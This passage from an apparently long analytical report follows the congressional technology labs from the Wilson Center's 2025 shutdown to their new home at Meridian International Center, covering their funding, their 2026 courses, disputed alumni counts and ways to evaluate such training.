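Congress still seems to be short of technical talent. In 2026, Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* quoted Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation on a "dearth of technical talent" there. The foundation runs its own AI fellowship for mid-career staff, so it has an interest in reporting a shortage. The shortage suggests that whatever the labs achieved was small compared with the need, but it doesn't prove that the labs failed, since AI moved quickly and many of the people they taught had probably left.

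### What a fair test would measure

Researchers can measure whether a short course teaches people anything. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) compared a control group with people who had role-played the training of a language model. The trained group scored 55.2 on a scale of AI literacy and the control group scored 51.4, a statistically significant difference. The gain was largest in understanding data, and the groups did not clearly differ on AI ethics or on recognizing when AI is trying to persuade them. The participants were not policymakers, but the uneven results are a good reason to test particular skills instead of asking whether people liked the course.

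A test for aides would have to be written carefully, because technical knowledge can be hard to separate from opinion. In 2016 MacSurfer, an Apple news site, hoped the Cybersecurity Lab would teach Congress that a back door in encryption is open to everyone. That claim is partly technical and partly one side of a policy argument. With a good question, aides could explain how a back door might fail and still decide for themselves whether the risk is worth taking.

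Effects on legislation are harder to measure. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in the Congress of 2019 and 2020 that randomly assigned some offices to get help from researchers on child and family policy. Those offices were over 20 percent more likely than the others to introduce bills on the subject that included research evidence, though this does not show that the bills were good. They did not introduce more bills, so a simple count would have missed the effect. The researchers were testing their own program, which helped offices with whatever they were already working on. That kind of help is more likely to show up in a bill than a general course is.

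Members of the same group developed a way to measure changes that don't result in a bill. Long, Green and colleagues surveyed 80 congressional staff about how they used research, how much they valued it and how often they dealt with researchers (*Proceedings from the 13th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*). A similar survey of lab applicants could ask whom they call when they have a technical question, and whether they still call the people they met on the course.

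The Wilson Center could have run a randomized trial cheaply, because it had more applicants than places. It could have chosen among qualified applicants by lottery and tested both groups before the course, just after it and a year later. Applicants who lost the lottery could have taken a lab once the trial was over. Some would have taken another course in the meantime, such as ITIF's, so the trial would have measured what the lab added to the training already available.

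A study that tested participants' knowledge would have needed a manageable number of people. Suppose half of the untrained applicants could pass a basic test, and the lab raised that to 70 percent. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 90 trained and 90 untrained applicants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, so four classes would be enough.

Suppose a trial measured whether an aide's office introduced an AI bill that outside experts judged technically sound, and the lab raised the chance of that from 5 percent to 7 percent. To detect that increase, researchers would need about 2,200 people in each group, nearly twice as many as the Center taught in nine years. A trial could have shown whether aides learned the material, but it probably would have missed a real effect of that size on legislation.

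## Why did the labs leave the Wilson Center, and where are they now?

The labs left because the Wilson Center lost almost everyone who could run them. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Continues the Reduction of the Federal Bureaucracy* (2025), Trump signed an executive order on 14 March 2025 to shrink seven federal bodies, including the Center. The order, which the Federal Register (2025) published six days later, required each body to stop any work the law did not require and cut the rest to the legal minimum. The Center had started the labs without a mandate from Congress, so they were an obvious program to cut.

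### Three weeks in spring 2025

On Monday 31 March, four members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, entered the Center's offices and began taking over its systems. Mark Green, the former Republican congressman who had succeeded Harman as president, resigned the next day. The New York Times reported both events in *Workers at Wilson Center Put on Leave as Trump Seeks Shutdown* (2025), and one of its sources said Green had to choose between resigning and being fired. A White House official said that Green had "resigned voluntarily" and that Natasha Jacome was the new president, according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk's task force shuts down DC think tank Wilson Center*.

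On Thursday 3 April, almost all of the staff, about 130 people, went on leave. High North News' *Research Institute Wilson Center Shuts Down After Executive Order* reported that only five people would remain: the president, two federal employees and two researchers on fellowships. The Center also canceled its planned events, including a discussion of wildlife trafficking due that day, as Bravender (2025) reported for E&E News in *Inside Trump's takedown of a prominent DC think tank*. Five months later, Bravender (2025) called the Center "a shell of its former self" in *Think tank reorients after Trump squeeze*.

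Donors had paid for much of the labs' work, but this did not protect the labs, because the order limited the Center's activities as well as its spending, and the people who organized the classes worked for the Center. The Center had described its congressional charter and federal funding as safeguards for its nonpartisan mission, but in 2025 those federal ties allowed a president to restrict it.

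### The labs that were on the calendar

That spring's Advanced AI Lab was scheduled to start on 21 March, a week after the order, and to meet again on 28 March and 4 April. The staff went on leave on 3 April, so the class could have met twice before they left. It almost certainly didn't meet at the Center again, because the Center had canceled its events and had nobody to run a class. If the course ended after two sessions, nobody in it could have met the five-session requirement to become an alumnus. The teachers may have finished the course somewhere else, but no account of that has appeared.

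The Center had planned to open applications for its summer congressional lab on 31 March, the day the DOGE team arrived. The first class was due on 16 May, and a lab for executive branch staff was to follow on 25 July. The Center very probably held neither lab. In late November 2026 its website still listed all three courses as "Future Sessions", but the page appears to be abandoned, so the listing is not evidence that anyone taught them.

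### From the Wilson Center to Meridian

Wicker, who had directed STIP since about 2022, went to the Meridian International Center as vice president for technology, innovation and space. Meridian announced the move in the undated *Meridian Expands Senior Leadership to Drive Strategic Growth and Global Engagement*, but Wicker was in the post by mid-October 2025. Meridian, founded in 1960, is a nonpartisan organization that introduces foreign diplomats to Washington, briefs companies on world affairs and runs exchange programs for the State Department.

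On 14 October 2025, Meridian held a reception to "officially welcome" the labs. Wicker gave the toast with Teresa Carlson, a Meridian trustee who leads the policy institute of the venture capital firm General Catalyst. The guests included alumni of the labs. In its photographs, Meridian names people from the FBI, the State Department, the Environmental Protection Agency and other agencies, but nobody from a congressional office. Ten days later, Meridian International Center (2025) announced the Center for Technology, Innovation, and Space, which Wicker leads and which now houses the labs.

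Meridian partnered on the reception with SeedAI, a nonprofit that works on AI policy and its effects on communities across the country. Elizabeth Newbury of SeedAI attended. She had worked with Wicker at STIP and had directed the Wilson Center's Serious Games Initiative, which made games about public policy. There is no evidence beyond the reception that Newbury helped arrange the move. Wicker is a more direct link between SeedAI and the labs, since he sits on SeedAI's board, according to Meridian.

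It is unclear whether the Wilson Center formally agreed to the transfer, and neither organization appears to have published an agreement. Meridian uses the labs' name, dates them to 2016 and counts their earlier students as alumni, as a legal successor would. But an organization that had hired the program's director could do the same without a formal agreement if the old host did not object, and the Wilson Center had little reason to object in 2025. The labs' main assets were a reputation, a syllabus and a list of contacts. The Kennan Institute, the Center's large program on Russia, had more to settle when it became an independent nonprofit that November, because it took its remaining endowment and its library with it.

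### Who pays now

Meridian's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) names no funder for the labs, but its list of donors to the whole organization gives some idea of who might be paying. SeedAI gave between $10,000 and $24,999, which could have been its share of the reception. General Catalyst, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and NVIDIA (King's later employer) each gave between $100,000 and $249,999. Neither the Hewlett Foundation nor Open Philanthropy is on the list by name.

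None of this shows that a technology company pays for the labs. Meridian runs hundreds of programs a year, and these firms may be paying for any of them or for membership of its corporate council. The list may also predate any donor who came in with the labs, because the accounts published with it end on 30 September 2025, two weeks before the reception.

Even so, the difficulty visible on the Seattle trip has grown. Companies that Congress may want to regulate used to supply some of the labs' speakers, and now they also help support the labs' host. Outsiders can also learn less about who provides the money. The Wilson Center's rule was to disclose gifts of $1,000 or more, whereas Meridian's list includes an anonymous donor of $100,000 to $249,999. The simplest remedy would be for Meridian to publish a separate list of the labs' funders.

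### The courses of 2026

Meridian announced three AI courses for the second half of 2026. It also offers a Cybersecurity Lab, on the subject the series began with, but gives no dates.

| Course | When | Where and how | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab | 22 June to 3 August | Six Monday mornings at Meridian | US government staff |
| Advanced AI Lab | 25 September to 6 November | Six Friday afternoons at Open Gov Hub, in downtown Washington | US government staff with earlier training in AI |
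| Diplomatic AI Lab (pilot) | Applications due before 18 September | Two consecutive days at Meridian | Staff of embassies and multilateral organizations |

The summer lab was much like the Wilson Center's. Meridian advertised an introduction to AI, hands-on workshops and sessions on national security, China, and new research and applications. Sessions lasted two and a half hours instead of two, and came with breakfast instead of drinks. The one new subject was "compute infrastructure", meaning the chips and data centers on which AI runs. It seems to have replaced "computational governance", which the Wilson Center listed on its 2025 schedule without defining it. That makes it a little more likely that the earlier session was also about computing power and not about fairness.

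The Wilson Center had limited its pilot of the Advanced AI Lab to people who had completed the introductory lab, but Meridian also accepted applicants who could show other training in AI. As a result, the teachers can no longer assume that everyone has covered the same material. The advertised topics included safety, cybersecurity, scientific discovery, deepfakes and AI's economic impacts. The last of these had not been a session in the Wilson Center's advanced course. Participants also test AI models on realistic problems.

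The pilot for diplomats is the biggest change. All the earlier courses were for people who worked for the US government, and the six-week labs still are. Embassy staff work for other governments, whose aims on AI may differ from Washington's. Diplomats are Meridian's usual audience, though, and 893 of them, from 129 embassies, took part in its programs in 2025. The pilot is a beginners' course that includes AI safety, which the introductory lab at the Wilson Center never covered by name, and Meridian ties the subject to international negotiations over how to govern AI. The pilot lasts only two days, so it covers less than the six-week labs and gives participants no time between sessions to try out at work what they have learned. Meridian is also keeping a waiting list of people outside the government, so it may open the labs further.

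The other rules are much the same, except that Meridian gives a certificate to anyone who attends five of the six sessions or both days of the short course, according to Meridian International Center's *The Meridian Tech Labs*.

### The figure of 1,500 alumni

Meridian says that the labs have 1,500 alumni, while the Wilson Center's last figure was more than 1,200. The apparent growth of about a quarter since spring 2025 is probably not real.

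The Wilson Center counted participants and used "alumni" only for those who had attended at least five sessions. If Meridian uses the word the same way, there must have been more than 1,500 participants, because some people always miss too many sessions to qualify. Meridian was already citing 1,500 alumni when it advertised the June 2026 lab. To add 300 alumni by then, the organizers would have needed to fill twelve classes of 25 in little more than a year, with nobody dropping out, and the labs had no host for part of that time.

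The difference could have more ordinary explanations. "More than 1,200" may have been an old or cautious figure. Meridian may be counting everyone who ever enrolled, counting people twice if they took two labs, or including people who attended only a masterclass. Classes may also have become larger. Meridian has not explained how it counts, so the difference between the two figures is not a reliable measure of what it has done since the move.

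### What the Wilson Center brought back

The Wilson Center returned to teaching congressional staff in 2026, but on foreign policy rather than technology. On 2 February it announced that it was restarting the six-week course on which King had modeled the Cybersecurity Lab. *DOGE-targeted think tank restarts fellowships* (Bravender, 2026) reported the announcement. The course is now called the Congressional Fellowship Program, and the Wilson Center describes it as training in "today's evolving foreign policy landscape".

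The first class ran from 27 March to 8 May and had 29 fellows. The Wilson Center says it draws equal numbers from Democratic and Republican offices, but an odd number of fellows can't be split equally unless at least one worked for neither party. Jacome pointed out that the class included staff who work on appropriations, the bills that provide the Center's federal money. The Center has had an interest in friendly aides since it founded the labs, and that interest has grown since it nearly closed.

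A second class was scheduled for six Fridays between 18 September and 30 October. Four of those were also dates for Meridian's Advanced AI Lab. Both programs require attendance at five of six sessions, so a congressional aide could not have completed both unless they met at different times of day. The two programs were once in the same building and shared a format and an alumni network.

The Wilson Center no longer seems to offer any technology training. Its website menu used to include "Congressional Technology Labs", but by September 2026 it listed only fellowships. A fellow may still hear about chips or cyberattacks in a session on China, but that is not a course on how the technology works.

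### Congress in late 2026

In the last week of October 2026, Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed in 1995. The new version would be called the Congressional Office of Technology. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is one of the cosponsors. According to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026), the office would report on new technologies and answer lawmakers' questions within two weeks. Its staff might include scientists and engineers on leave from universities or industry for up to a year.

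An office like that could give a member an expert answer about a particular bill, which the labs cannot do. The labs would still be useful, because an aide has to know enough to ask a good question and notice a poor answer. The plan also shares the labs' problem with turnover. Experts who stay for a year would leave at about the time they had learned how Congress works, just as many aides leave soon after learning how AI works.

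The bill's prospects are poor. It was introduced about two months before the end of the congressional session, similar bills failed in earlier Congresses, and this one provides no money. The most recent request for such an office was for $6 million.

Senate aides also lack access to some of the technology. In September 2026, McDaniel (2026) reported for NPR in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* that Senate offices could use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not the more powerful systems at the center of the debate over AI safety. Harman had complained in 2015 that members were regulating technologies they had never used. Security may be a good reason for the restriction, but the restriction makes a class where aides can test AI models more valuable, at least if the class offers more advanced models than their offices do.

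Aides who want a six-week course now have several to choose from. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, teaches its *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* through what it calls a "market-oriented lens". Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy is piloting a *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship* on how to write laws that agencies can carry out with the technology they have. One of the fellowship's two funders, the Hewlett Foundation, also paid for the first Cybersecurity Lab.
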